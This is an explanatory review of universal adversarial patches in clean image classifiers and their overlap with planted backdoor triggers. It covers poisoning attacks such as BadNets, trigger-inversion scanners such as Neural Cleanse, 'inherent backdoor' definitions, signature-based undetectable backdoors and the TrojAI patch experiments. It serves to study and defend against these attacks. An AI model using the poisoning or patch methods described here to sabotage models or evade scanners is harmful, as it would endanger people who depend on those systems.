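# Universal adversarial patches in clean image classifiers and their likeness to backdoor triggers

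## Universal perturbations, patches and backdoor triggers

A universal adversarial patch is a small picture that makes an image classifier give one particular wrong label to almost any photograph it is pasted onto. A backdoor trigger has the same effect in a classifier that somebody has tampered with. Researchers first described universal perturbations, which include these patches, in 2016 as a weakness of ordinary models, and separately began studying backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 as a form of sabotage. The two lines of research overlap when somebody inspects a finished model, because a search for a hidden trigger may well find a small pattern that works, and the inspector then has to decide whether anybody put it there.

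A *clean model* is a classifier trained on untampered data with an untampered procedure. The *target class* is the label a pattern makes the model assign to images, and a *trigger* is any pattern that does this reliably, whatever its origin. An *injected backdoor* is a deliberately implanted response to a trigger. A trigger found in a clean model is a *natural trigger*, though authors also write of natural backdoors, natural trojans and natural vulnerabilities.

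### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function f that turns this list into one score per class. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, so f gives 1,000 scores. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toaster become 67%, 24% and 9%. The label is the class with the highest probability, however small its lead.

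An image classifier passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in those layers, called weights, determine its output. Training sets the weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the training algorithm as a search for weights that minimise the total loss over a set of labelled images, where the loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. At a probability of 90% the loss is about 0.1, and at 1% it is 4.6. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then changes each weight slightly in that direction.

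An attacker can use the same method that trains a classifier to alter a photograph. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to minimise the loss for an incorrect label. A change too faint for a person to see is often enough. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A standard adversarial example is made for a single photograph, so the attacker has to start again for the next.

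### One perturbation for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), presented at a computer-vision conference in 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked whether adding one fixed pattern could change a classifier's label for nearly all photographs. They required the pattern to stay under a size limit and to change the labels of at least a chosen share of natural images.

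"Size" can mean several things here, and the choice matters a good deal later on. Three measures are in common use:

- The **L-infinity** norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A limit of 10 lets every number in the picture move, but none of them by more than 10 steps out of 255.
- The **L2** norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. It works as a total budget. On a 224 by 224 image, a budget of 2,000 pays for a change of about 5 steps in every colour value, or for swinging about 20 pixels from black to white and leaving the rest alone.
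- The **L0** norm counts the pixels that change and ignores how much each of them changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a blank pattern and go through a set of photographs one at a time. If a photograph keeps its original label with the pattern added, they compute the smallest further change that would give it a different label, add that change to the pattern, and bring the pattern back within the size limit. They go through the whole set several times, until the pattern changes enough labels. They used 10,000 training photographs, ten per class, and tested the pattern on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which they had not used to build it.

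| Network | Labels changed, L-infinity limit 10 | Labels changed, L2 limit 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

An average validation image has an L2 norm of about 50,000, and the patterns behind the second column have about 4% of that norm. The search also requires little data. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation images. All six networks are now more than ten years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they established that universal perturbations exist.

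They are fooling rates, which count any change of label. The search asked for no label in particular, although most images ended up in a few dominant labels anyway. An attacker usually wants a specific one. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, put the targeted problem in a single line. With d for the perturbation, t for the target class, L for the cross-entropy loss and ε for the size limit, it reads:

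minimise over d: the average over images x of L(f(x + d), t), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The standard way to solve it is projected gradient descent. Each step adds the current d to a batch of images, computes the gradient of the average loss towards t with respect to d, moves d a step downhill, and pulls it back inside the limit if it has left. Averaging makes the pattern universal, because a change that helps on one photograph but hurts on most others raises the average loss, so the search drops it. As Park and colleagues note, the only technical difference from a standard adversarial perturbation is that a single d has to work for every input.

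The corresponding measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of images carrying the pattern that the model assigns to t. Park and colleagues add that there is no natural cutoff above which a pattern counts as universal; the rate required depends on the context. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) presented what they believed were the first effective targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet. More recently, in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) attacked seven ordinarily trained networks and measured an average success rate of 79.4%, excluding images that already belonged to the target class. On ImageNet, the rate was 71.4% for a ResNet-50, 70.1% for a VGG-19 and 58.4% for a GoogLeNet. It was 99.7% for a small network that classifies sign-language letters.

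These success rates depend on the search algorithm as well as on the model. When Sun and colleagues attacked the same GoogLeNet with two other algorithms for finding faint universal patterns, one reached 28.1% and the other 64.0%. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best pattern could achieve, and a low rate may only mean that the search was weak.

### Patches

A faint pattern spread over the whole picture is awkward to apply outside a computer, since it has to touch every pixel. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the demand for faintness and confined the change to one region, which they replaced entirely. The usual way of writing this uses a mask m, with one entry between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern p:

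x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where the mask m is 0, the photograph is unchanged, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a patch of 22 by 22 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, the mask is 1 on 484 pixels and 0 on the other 49,692, so the patch covers just under 1% of the picture. A pixel with a red value of 200 in the photograph and 30 in the pattern becomes 30 inside the patch and stays at 200 outside it. If the mask were 0.2 everywhere, that pixel would become 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 30 = 166, and the pattern would appear as a faint overlay on the whole image. The same formula therefore covers blended patterns as well as pasted ones.

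That patch is very small by the L0 norm but can be very large by the other two. Single values may change by the full 255 steps, and the L2 norm can reach about 9,700, nearly five times the limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed. A defence against faint perturbations is therefore not guaranteed to work against patches, as Brown and colleagues warned.

Each training step draws a random photograph, location, rotation and scale, pastes in the current patch, and computes the log probability that the model gives to the target class. The patch is then adjusted to raise the average log probability. Since cross-entropy is the negative of this log probability, this is the targeted problem of the previous section, except that the patch is pasted in rather than added, and the average is over placements as well as images. The best-known demonstration used a printed sticker trained jointly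 against five ImageNet networks. One of the five, a VGG16, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was much less effective than the trained patches.

Brown and colleagues believed, but did not test, that the patch works because the search makes it more salient than any real object. They reasoned that a training photograph may show several things but has only one label, so the network has to learn which item is the most salient.

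Even quite small patches can work on clean models. Sun and colleagues tested an existing method, whose patches cover 2% of the image, on six networks and reached the target class 60.1% of the time on average. Comparisons with other papers need care because authors define success differently. For example, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) count any misclassification as a success, which is easier to achieve than reaching the target class.

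### Planting a trigger

All the patterns so far exploit an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor attack begins before training. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays an outside party to train a model, or who downloads a trained one, and showed that a dishonest supplier can plant a trigger by *poisoning* the training data. The supplier chooses a trigger and a target class, copies a share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, labels them as the target class, and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds as usual. Because the trigger always appears with the same label, the model learns through gradient descent to use it like any other predictive feature.

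Gu and colleagues' main example is a classifier that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. The poisoned model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On signs without it, the model's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without poisoning. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign in the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

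The user's own tests don't reveal the backdoor, because the test images carry no stickers. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of the image. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

The stop-sign sticker is a *class-pair trigger*, meaning that the attacker cares only about images of one source class. An *all-class trigger* makes the model assign images of every class to the target class. Both kinds occur in clean and tampered models, but all-class triggers are harder to find because the same pattern has to work on images from every other class.

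Poisoning differs from a patch attack in that the attacker can choose the pattern, such as a Post-it or a single pixel, and training fits the model to it. An attacker who targets a clean model has to use whatever pattern the search produces, which tends to look odd. Gu and colleagues made the same distinction. They knew of universal perturbations, and described adversarial inputs in general as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack introduces a backdoor.

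### Searching for a trigger

Now take the position of the user, who has a finished model, a few correctly labelled images, and no knowledge of how the supplier trained it. If there is a trigger, the user knows neither what it looks like nor which label it leads to. *Trigger inversion* tries to recover both by optimisation. The method that most later work builds on comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*. For a suspected target class t they solve

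minimise over m and p: the average over images x of L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · |m|

The first part rewards a pattern that makes the classifier assign images to class t. The second penalises the pattern's size, measured by |m|, the sum of the mask's entries. If every entry is 0 or 1, this sum is the number of covered pixels. Entries may also lie between 0 and 1, because a plain count of pixels would give gradient descent no usable gradient. The program adjusts the weight λ during the optimisation so that the pattern shrinks but still works on more than 99% of the images.

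One run gives the smallest trigger that the search can find for one label. The program repeats the run for every label and then looks for an unusually small trigger. It calculates the median trigger size and the median deviation from that size, then multiplies the deviation by a constant, 1.4826. It flags any label whose trigger is smaller than the median by more than twice this scaled deviation. Suppose the median trigger covers 100 pixels and the median deviation is 15, which scales to about 22. A label with a trigger of 40 pixels then gets an anomaly index of 60 / 22, or about 2.7, and the program reports a backdoor. Programs that check models for backdoors in this way are called scanners. In the original experiments, the six tampered models all scored above 3 and their clean counterparts all scored below 2.

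Trigger inversion is very similar to the patch attack of Brown and colleagues. Both hold the weights fixed, paste a pattern into clean images and use gradient descent to minimise the average loss for a target class. They differ in minor ways. The attack maximises the success rate for a patch of fixed size, whereas inversion minimises the size of the pattern needed to reach a fixed success rate. The attack also averages over positions, while inversion places the mask wherever it works best. Both calculations use only the model's weights and a set of images, with no information about the model's history, so if a clean model happens to have a small universal patch for some label, inversion is a good way to find it.

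Finding a small trigger therefore does not by itself show that somebody planted it. Wang, Yao and colleagues start from the hard-to-dispute point that if an attacker has planted a working trigger of 500 pixels, the smallest working trigger for that label covers at most 500 pixels. Tampering thus implies a small trigger, but the scanner relies on the converse, which holds only if clean models have no label that is far easier to reach than the others. That is an empirical claim, and a handful of clean models is weak evidence for it. Their definitions do not support it either, because they separate backdoors from adversarial attacks on the ground that an adversarial modification is specific to one image and fails on others, which is true of standard perturbations but false of universal ones.

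Inversion often returns a pattern close to the one the attacker used, but it can also return a different one, because the optimisation looks for the smallest pattern that works and the planted one may not be the smallest. In a face-recognition model with a planted square of 3,481 pixels, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern with a mask size of 311, in a different part of the image and with a different look. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, make the more general point that direct inversion can yield transformations that are not specific to the injected backdoor, so they add constraints on the model's internal activations.

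In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a trigger of about 22 by 22 pixels in a publicly available, unpoisoned VGG16. It sent 93.82% of the ImageNet validation images to one class. Wang, Yao and colleagues used a white square of 24 by 24 pixels when they planted a trigger in a face-recognition model with images of the same dimensions. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and 93.82% is below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, but an inspector could not tell from size alone which of these two patterns had been planted.

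This difficulty matters in practice because scanning of this kind is among the best tools available. The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI, in which teams competed to pick tampered models out of large collections. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach in the competition. They also write that natural triggers blur the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one. A user who finds a small trigger may therefore end up accusing an honest supplier of tampering, and it is unclear what the trigger proves about how the model was made.

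Researchers interpret natural triggers in three ways. Tao and colleagues treat a natural trigger as a backdoor because an attacker can exploit it just as well as a planted one. On their view, the trigger proves that the model is vulnerable, but not that someone tampered with it. Reese and colleagues consider it an ordinary patch attack on a clean model, which succeeds less often than a planted trigger and belongs to a different class of attack. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, hold that a natural trigger consists of the features that distinguish the target class from the others. Any accurate model has to learn those features, so they take only a trigger made of different features as a sign of tampering.

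## The view that a universal trigger in a clean model is a backdoor

Tao and colleagues argued in 2022 that a classifier can have a backdoor that nobody put there. Tao, Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the argument, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, at a security conference in 2024. They compare classifiers with ordinary software, in which a programmer may leave the same hole by mistake or on purpose. Either way, an intruder who finds the hole can use it, and the owner has to close it. Security analysts therefore check a program for known kinds of weakness before release, without first asking who caused them. On this view, they should check classifiers the same way. If a sticker can make a driving system read stop signs as speed-limit signs, the passengers are in danger whether or not the supplier intended the flaw.

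The attacker in their threat model has a clean, trained model and a few sample images, and played no part in the training. This is a modest assumption, since anyone can download trained classifiers from public websites. The attacker then searches for either an all-class trigger or a class-pair trigger.

Another argument for this view is that a user who downloads a model can test whether a small pattern misdirects it, but can't apply a definition that depends on how the model was trained.

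### A definition without an origin

Tao and colleagues say a model has a "backdoor vulnerability" if someone can find a trigger with four properties. Below, f is the model, g is the transformation that applies the trigger, t is the target class and L is the cross-entropy loss.

The model must have good accuracy on ordinary images:

average over labelled images (x, y) of L(f(x), y) ≤ η

Here η is a small threshold. Without this condition, a classifier that labels everything "toaster" would count as backdoored by any pattern.

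The trigger must also be exploitable, meaning that it leads to the target class, and uniform, meaning that one transformation works on most of the images. A single inequality covers both:

average over images x of the source class of L(f(g(x)), t) ≤ τ

For an all-class trigger, the average includes images of every class. If τ were 0.1, the model would have to give the target class a probability of roughly 90% on a typical image with the trigger. The definition doesn't set values for the thresholds, and in the experiments the researchers judge triggers by attack success rate instead.

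Finally, the trigger must not change what a person would call the image. With H for a person's labelling, this is:

average over images x of L(H(g(x)), H(x)) ≤ γ

This condition excludes the trivial trigger that covers the whole photograph with a picture of a toaster. It is weaker than the usual requirement that an adversarial change be invisible. A yellow square on a stop sign is easy to see but still meets the condition, because people read the sign correctly.

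Tao and colleagues deliberately leave the training data, the training procedure and anybody's intentions out of these inequalities. They consider a backdoor's origin only afterwards, when they divide backdoors into injected ones, which require malicious tampering, and inherent ones, which exist in models trained with trusted data and procedures.

An optimisation loop can't practically include a human judge, so they replace the last condition with a measurable one. They choose a representation h of the image and a distance Φ, and require the distance between h(g(x)) and h(x) to stay below a bound β. For a patch, h leaves the image unchanged and Φ counts the changed pixels. For a colour filter, h may compute style statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values, so that a uniform change of tone counts as one change of style rather than thousands of changed pixels.

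### Why they do not call it a universal perturbation

Universal perturbations had already been named and studied by 2022, but Tao and colleagues consider the concept too narrow for their purpose. As they describe it, a universal perturbation changes pixel values within an L-infinity limit and causes errors without steering the model toward any particular label. A patch exceeds that limit. A colour filter changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the photograph, so adding one fixed pattern to every photograph cannot reproduce it. They also tested a method that certifies models against L-infinity universal perturbations, and it could not certify any images that carried a natural patch trigger.

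The objection is only partly fair to the older work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an L2 limit as well as an L-infinity one, and *BackWeak* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that learn by copying other models, restates their definition for a general norm, although the pattern is still added to the image and has no target. By the end of 2017, Poursaeed and colleagues had made targeted perturbations and Brown and colleagues had pasted patches onto images, so neither restriction remained. For patches, the supposed gap had therefore closed five years before the first version of the paper by Tao and colleagues. Neither version of that paper cites *Adversarial Patch*, and one of the two works that the 2024 version cites for universal perturbations in general has "double targeted" in its title. The objection is more convincing for filters and for triggers whose pattern varies from image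 to image.

### How the search works

No one knows in advance what a natural trigger looks like, so Tao and colleagues use planted triggers as a guide. They take the transformation that an existing backdoor attack applies and search for a version of it that works on a clean model.

They need two general forms of g. The pixel-space form is close to the patch formula of the previous section:

g(x) = (1 − m(x)) · x + m(x) · p(x)

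The mask m and the pattern p may now depend on the image. If both are constant, g pastes in an ordinary patch, but if a small network computes them, g can add a different pattern in a different place for each image.

The feature-space form is for changes of colour, texture and style:

g(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x)))

The encoder is an existing network that turns the image into a set of features, and the decoder turns features back into an image. One convolutional layer between them mixes neighbouring features using a small table of weights, and the search adjusts only those weights. The encoder and decoder don't have to come from the model under attack.

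With θ for the adjustable values in either form, the search solves

minimise over θ: the average over images x of L(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · (Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β)^b

where λ and k are weights and b is greater than 1. The first term is the exploitation loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in the target class. The second is the penalty for size. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 1 and b is 10. A trigger at half the permitted size then has a penalty of 0.001, a trigger exactly at the bound has a penalty of 1, and one that exceeds the bound by a fifth has a penalty of about 6. The search can use most of its allowance almost for free but pays steeply for going over. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, always favours a smaller trigger.

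Gradient descent then adjusts θ on 300 clean images for an ImageNet model and 100 for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. Triggers that vary with the image need 2,000 images for ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. For all-class triggers, the researchers tried five or six random target classes and measured success on the whole test set. For class-pair triggers, they tried three to five random pairs and measured success on all test images of the source class.

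They accept a natural trigger only if it is no larger than its planted counterpart, using a measure of size that suits the attack. A natural patch is compared with planted patches, and a natural filter with planted filters. This rule prevents the search from succeeding just by changing more of the image than a real attacker did. However, where attackers have used a very large trigger, a very large natural one is also allowed.

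### Four classes of trigger and one new one

Tao and colleagues sorted eleven planted attacks on vision models into four classes, according to what the size limit applies to.

- Class I limits the number of changed pixels. Ordinary patches belong here, and so does the "dynamic" attack, in which a fixed function looks at each photograph and decides what pattern to insert and where. In a clean DenseNet-161 the researchers found a natural version that covered 6% of the image and made the model label every cat as a bird.
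- Class II limits the L2 norm of the change. In the "invisible" attack, a network hides a short text, such as the number of the target class, in the picture as faint noise.
- Class III limits how strongly the pattern may show through at any pixel. The "blend" attack lays a cartoon or a random pattern over the whole photograph at an opacity of up to 20%. A colour value can then move by as much as 51 steps, about five times the L-infinity limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used.
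- Class IV limits the L2 norm of the change in features. Here the trigger may be an Instagram filter such as Gotham, which turns the picture greyish. In two clean ImageNet models, Tao and colleagues found filter-like changes that misdirected as many as 98% of the images of a source class.

WaNet, a planted attack that bends the lines in an image very slightly, had no convincing natural counterpart. The all-class natural versions reached the target class on fewer than half the images in each of 20 CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues explain that such bending does not happen in the real world, so a clean model has no chance to learn it. They therefore claim that most planted attacks, but not all, have natural versions.

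They also used the definition to predict a trigger. None of the attacks that they had sorted limited its changes in frequency space, so they guessed that clean models might be weak there too. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry its broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The search mixes a fixed pattern into the waves and then turns the result back into pixels:

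g(x) = DFT⁻¹((1 − m) · DFT(x) + m · p)

Here the researchers measured the trigger's size with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and set the bound at 0.05. They found a trigger that sent images of all classes to one label with an average success rate of 89.40% on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. Most of the change was in the high frequencies, and it looked like raindrops or ripples on water. This is good evidence that the definition can lead to discoveries, but the size rule could not be applied because there was no planted trigger to compare with, so the researchers chose the bound themselves.

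Tao and colleagues report 315 natural triggers in 54 clean models, with at least one in every model. Forty of the models are vision models, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10, and 14 are language models. The single word "tomatoes" made one film-review classifier misclassify about 90% of the test reviews. Three existing scanners, run on the downloaded models, found 24, 53 and 65 natural triggers, all of them patches. The presence of a trigger in every model is more informative than the total of 315. The total depends on how many target classes and kinds of trigger the researchers tried, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable an average model is.

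### Whether the word "backdoor" adds anything

Other researchers knew most of the same facts but used different terms. Two years before the first version of this argument, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that a universal patch may "to some extent" count as a "ghost" backdoor, since it has a similar effect and comes from the model itself. They still distinguished the two, because an attacker can choose a planted trigger freely and planted triggers usually succeed more often. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) distinguishes backdoors, which adversaries insert at training time, from adversarial examples, which they create at test time, so by its definition a backdoor cannot be natural.

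*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) makes the comparison in the other direction. It calls planted pixel patterns weaker versions of universal perturbations, because the attacker has to change both the model and the image to get what a universal perturbation achieves by changing the image alone. If a natural trigger counts as a backdoor, a planted trigger can equally count as an adversarial patch.

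For a fixed patch with a target class, the new definition is mostly a new name for an adversarial patch, since the search problem and the resulting attack are the same. The definition is more useful for the other kinds of trigger, because patches, overlays, filters and frequency patterns all fall under one scheme and testers have something to look for in each case.

Taken literally, the definition is so general that it would count nearly every model with ordinary adversarial examples as backdoored. Tao and colleagues rely on uniformity to exclude standard adversarial examples, but g only has to be a function from images to images, and "find the smallest change that makes this model classify the image as a toaster" is such a function. In practice, the two general forms of g exclude these examples because they have a limited number of adjustable values. The boundary therefore depends on the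 search rather than the definition, and it is unclear once a network may draw a new pattern for each photograph.

The condition about human judgement has a similar weakness. The planted "composite" attack replaces half of the image with material from another class, so the natural version is allowed to cover half too. It succeeded almost every time. Tao and colleagues do not find this surprising, since half an image from another class is very likely to change the label. But a person who sees half a car and half an aeroplane might not say "car" either. Tao and colleagues rely on the size limit, rather than a test with people, as evidence that human judgement stays the same.

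A more basic problem is that all 54 models met the definition, so users can't use it to choose which one to download. They have to compare how large the triggers are and how often they succeed. The comparison with software also counts against the term. Engineers usually call an accidental hole a vulnerability and reserve "backdoor" for a deliberate one, because a deliberate hole is also a reason to distrust everything else from the same source. Tao and colleagues' argument supports calling these triggers vulnerabilities much better than it supports calling them backdoors.

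Researchers who adopted their term have had trouble describing natural backdoors without referring to their origin. *PELICAN* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues) extended the idea to models that analyse compiled programs, and described the backdoors as products of defects in the data or the training. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied models that read source code. It keeps the comparison with software vulnerabilities, but distinguishes natural backdoors from universal perturbations partly by origin, on the grounds that an attacker optimises a universal perturbation, whereas a natural trigger reflects a chance correlation the model learned from its training data. The distinction is hard to apply, because Chen and colleagues also find their natural triggers by optimisation. They regard the result as a probe for something the model has already learned, but one could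 describe an adversarial patch in the same way.

### Who would still need to plant a trigger

Some attackers still have a reason to tamper with a model, because a natural trigger doesn't serve every purpose. But it may well be enough for many of them. Someone who has a copy of the model, can put a strange-looking sticker in front of the camera and doesn't mind an occasional failure doesn't need to plant a backdoor.

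Other attackers want things that a clean model doesn't offer, such as a trigger of their own choice or a smaller trigger. Gu and colleagues used a Post-it note as their trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a single-pixel trigger in an ImageNet model, far smaller than the natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in a VGG16.

A planted backdoor can also work without any change to the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a text classifier rate every review that contained a certain name as positive, so other people's unaltered reviews set off the backdoor. They also planted a backdoor that switched a model from counting the faces in a photograph to identifying particular people. Known adversarial examples can also make a model perform a different task, but the change covers almost 90% of the image.

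The two attacks also require different kinds of access. An attacker who searches for a natural trigger needs the finished model, or one similar enough for the pattern to transfer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted their trigger by altering the code that computes the loss, and their attacker never sees the training data or the finished model. This difference weakens their claim that planting a pixel pattern puts the attacker in a "strictly inferior" position. An attacker who can slip a few lines into a popular code library, but can't obtain the models that others train with it, can plant a trigger more easily than find one.

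Exclusive control is the advantage that a natural trigger is least able to provide, because anyone with the model and some images can search for the same weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest supplier can keep a backdoor private. The supplier adds a mechanism based on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that others can check the signature but not forge one. The supplier can then use the key to change any input slightly and get any desired output. Someone who lacks the key and can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original model. Even after seeing working backdoored inputs, they can't make a new one, a property the paper calls non-replicability.

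This proof does not carry over directly to stickers. Anyone who photographs a sticker can print another, but the key holder computes a separate change for each input, which leaves no fixed pattern to copy. The guarantee also assumes that the inspector can't read the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger version for inspectors who can, but only for certain simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer, not for the deep classifiers that Tao and colleagues tested. A secret backdoor would be worth planting even in a model full of natural triggers, because the supplier could sell access to it. It would be worth more in a robust model, where outsiders would have no natural trigger to find.

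## The view that it is an ordinary patch attack, weaker than an injected trigger

The TrojAI competition began in 2020 and ran in rounds. In each round, only the organisers knew which models contained a backdoor. A separate test team, largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, trained more than 19,000 models for the competition and graded the scanners. About half of the models had injected backdoors.

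Natural triggers were a practical problem for the graders because each score depended on an answer key that listed every model as clean or poisoned. If a clean model has a patch that works just like an injected trigger, a scanner loses points for finding something real. If every clean model contains a backdoor, as Tao and colleagues hold, half of the key is wrong. Reese and colleagues therefore describe an experiment in which the test team attacked the models of Round 11, the last image-classification round in which teams competed to detect backdoors.

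They call the weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities" rather than "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model, and an unused weakness doesn't imply that intent. Their term is also broader than "natural trigger". It covers any feature of the input that somebody can change in a particular way to alter the model's label without altering the true class. For example, if a classifier of aerial photographs has learned to associate soccer fields with schools, an army could hide a base by building a soccer field next to it. The patch experiment tests only one kind of natural vulnerability.

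Reese and colleagues write that adversarial examples and trojans are "very similar" in behaviour. They distinguish the two in the usual way, by whether the weakness was trained in on purpose or found afterwards. The experiment tested whether there is also a measurable difference.

### The models and the patches

According to NIST's *image-classification-sep2022*, the public description of the Round 11 models, a program made the training images by pasting invented traffic signs onto photographs of real streets. Some models had to tell apart up to about 130 signs. The test set contained 216 models of three architectures, half of them poisoned, and each poisoned model had one, two or four triggers. Some triggers were coloured polygons stuck on the sign, and others were Instagram-style filters. A trigger could also be conditional, so that a polygon worked only in one part of the sign, in one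 colour or with one texture.

The test team searched only for patches that resembled the polygons. Competitors mostly used trigger inversion to look for polygons and caught the filters by other means, so a polygon-like patch in a clean model was the most likely to fool them. The restriction also kept the attacks plausible. A digital patch can be placed anywhere in an image, but a real adversary has to attach it to a physical object, and the team saw no automatic way to judge which attacks were feasible.

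The patches also had to work after the same processing as the real triggers. NIST's program placed the polygon after pasting the sign onto the street, and only then applied effects such as rain and fog. It positioned the polygon by rejection sampling, drawing random positions until one was acceptable. Gradient descent relies on calculating how a small change to the patch would change the loss, which can't be done directly through either the sampling or the weather effects. The team worked around this so that they could combine a clean image with a patch and get a picture essentially identical to those the model had seen in training. They then optimised the patch to make the model misclassify the images in a consistent way. They do not describe choosing a target class beforehand, so the optimisation could apparently settle on whichever wrong label was easiest to reach.

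They tried patches of three sizes in two places: in the background, at the top right corner of a 256 by 256 image, and on the sign itself. The percentages below for the background patches are calculated on the assumption that those patches were square.

| Patch | Area covered | Success rate of the optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| Background, large (48 pixels) | 3.5% of the image | Consistently high |
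| Background, medium (32 pixels) | 1.6% of the image | Slightly lower, with more spread between models |
| Background, small (16 pixels) | 0.4% of the image | Median usually below 20%, though some attacks did far better |
| On the sign, large | 50–75% of the sign | Similar to large background patches, but more variable |
| On the sign, medium | 35–50% of the sign | Lower and more variable |
| On the sign, small | 5–15% of the sign | Better on average than small background patches |

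The small patch on the sign is the important one because it matches the polygon triggers in size and position. The team ran each kind of attack five times per model, with a new random seed and a randomly chosen source class each time, and recorded the median and maximum of the five success rates. Across 216 models and six kinds of patch, this produced 6,480 patches.

Clean and poisoned models gave fairly similar results overall, and the poisoned ones were slightly harder to fool on average. But only the poisoned models had a group of unusually successful small and medium patches on the sign.

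### Black squares, noise and unfamiliar signs

A patch that covers most of a sign may change the label simply by hiding the sign. To check for this, the test team repeated the attacks with three kinds of unoptimised patch: plain black, random noise, and a traffic sign from outside the model's classes.

In the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. The unfamiliar sign had more effect in some models but was still much less effective than an optimised patch. The team's explanation for the effect of large background patches is that the model treats the patch as the main sign in the picture. Brown and colleagues had suggested something similar for their toaster sticker. But if adding a second sign in the corner were enough, the unfamiliar sign should have worked nearly as well. The optimised pattern must add something, perhaps by looking more like a sign to the model than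 a real sign does.

All three controls had more effect when placed on the traffic sign itself, and black was the most effective of them at every size. The large patches therefore probably succeed partly because they cover the sign, and a person who can see only a quarter of a sign may well misread it too. At the smallest size, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%, though black reached higher rates in some models. The optimised patches always did best, so the mere presence of a patch can't explain the success of the small ones.

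These controls confirm the difference in how freely an attacker can choose the pattern, because an arbitrary small patch has little effect on most of the models.

### Real triggers found by accident

The test team then examined the small patches for the poisoned models that had unusually high success rates, above 80%. Many were the planted triggers. The search used no information about the triggers, but it looked for any small patch that would reliably cause one error, so it sometimes found the one that NIST had trained into the model.

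Reese and colleagues report that 73% of the patches that happened to attack a source class with a planted trigger led to the same wrong label as that trigger. Among patches that attacked other source classes, 18% led to a label that was the target of some planted trigger in the model. Most of the recovered patches also looked like the original polygons. One had the same effect as an Instagram filter, although it was only a small patch on the sign.

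In a model with 100 classes and two planted targets, a patch that produced wrong labels at random would hit one of those targets about 2% of the time, well below the 18% observed. Patches don't produce labels at random, and some of the models had fewer classes, but the figure suggests that planting a trigger makes its target class easier to reach, even from classes the trigger was never meant to affect. NIST had tried to prevent this by also training the models on images from other classes that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels.

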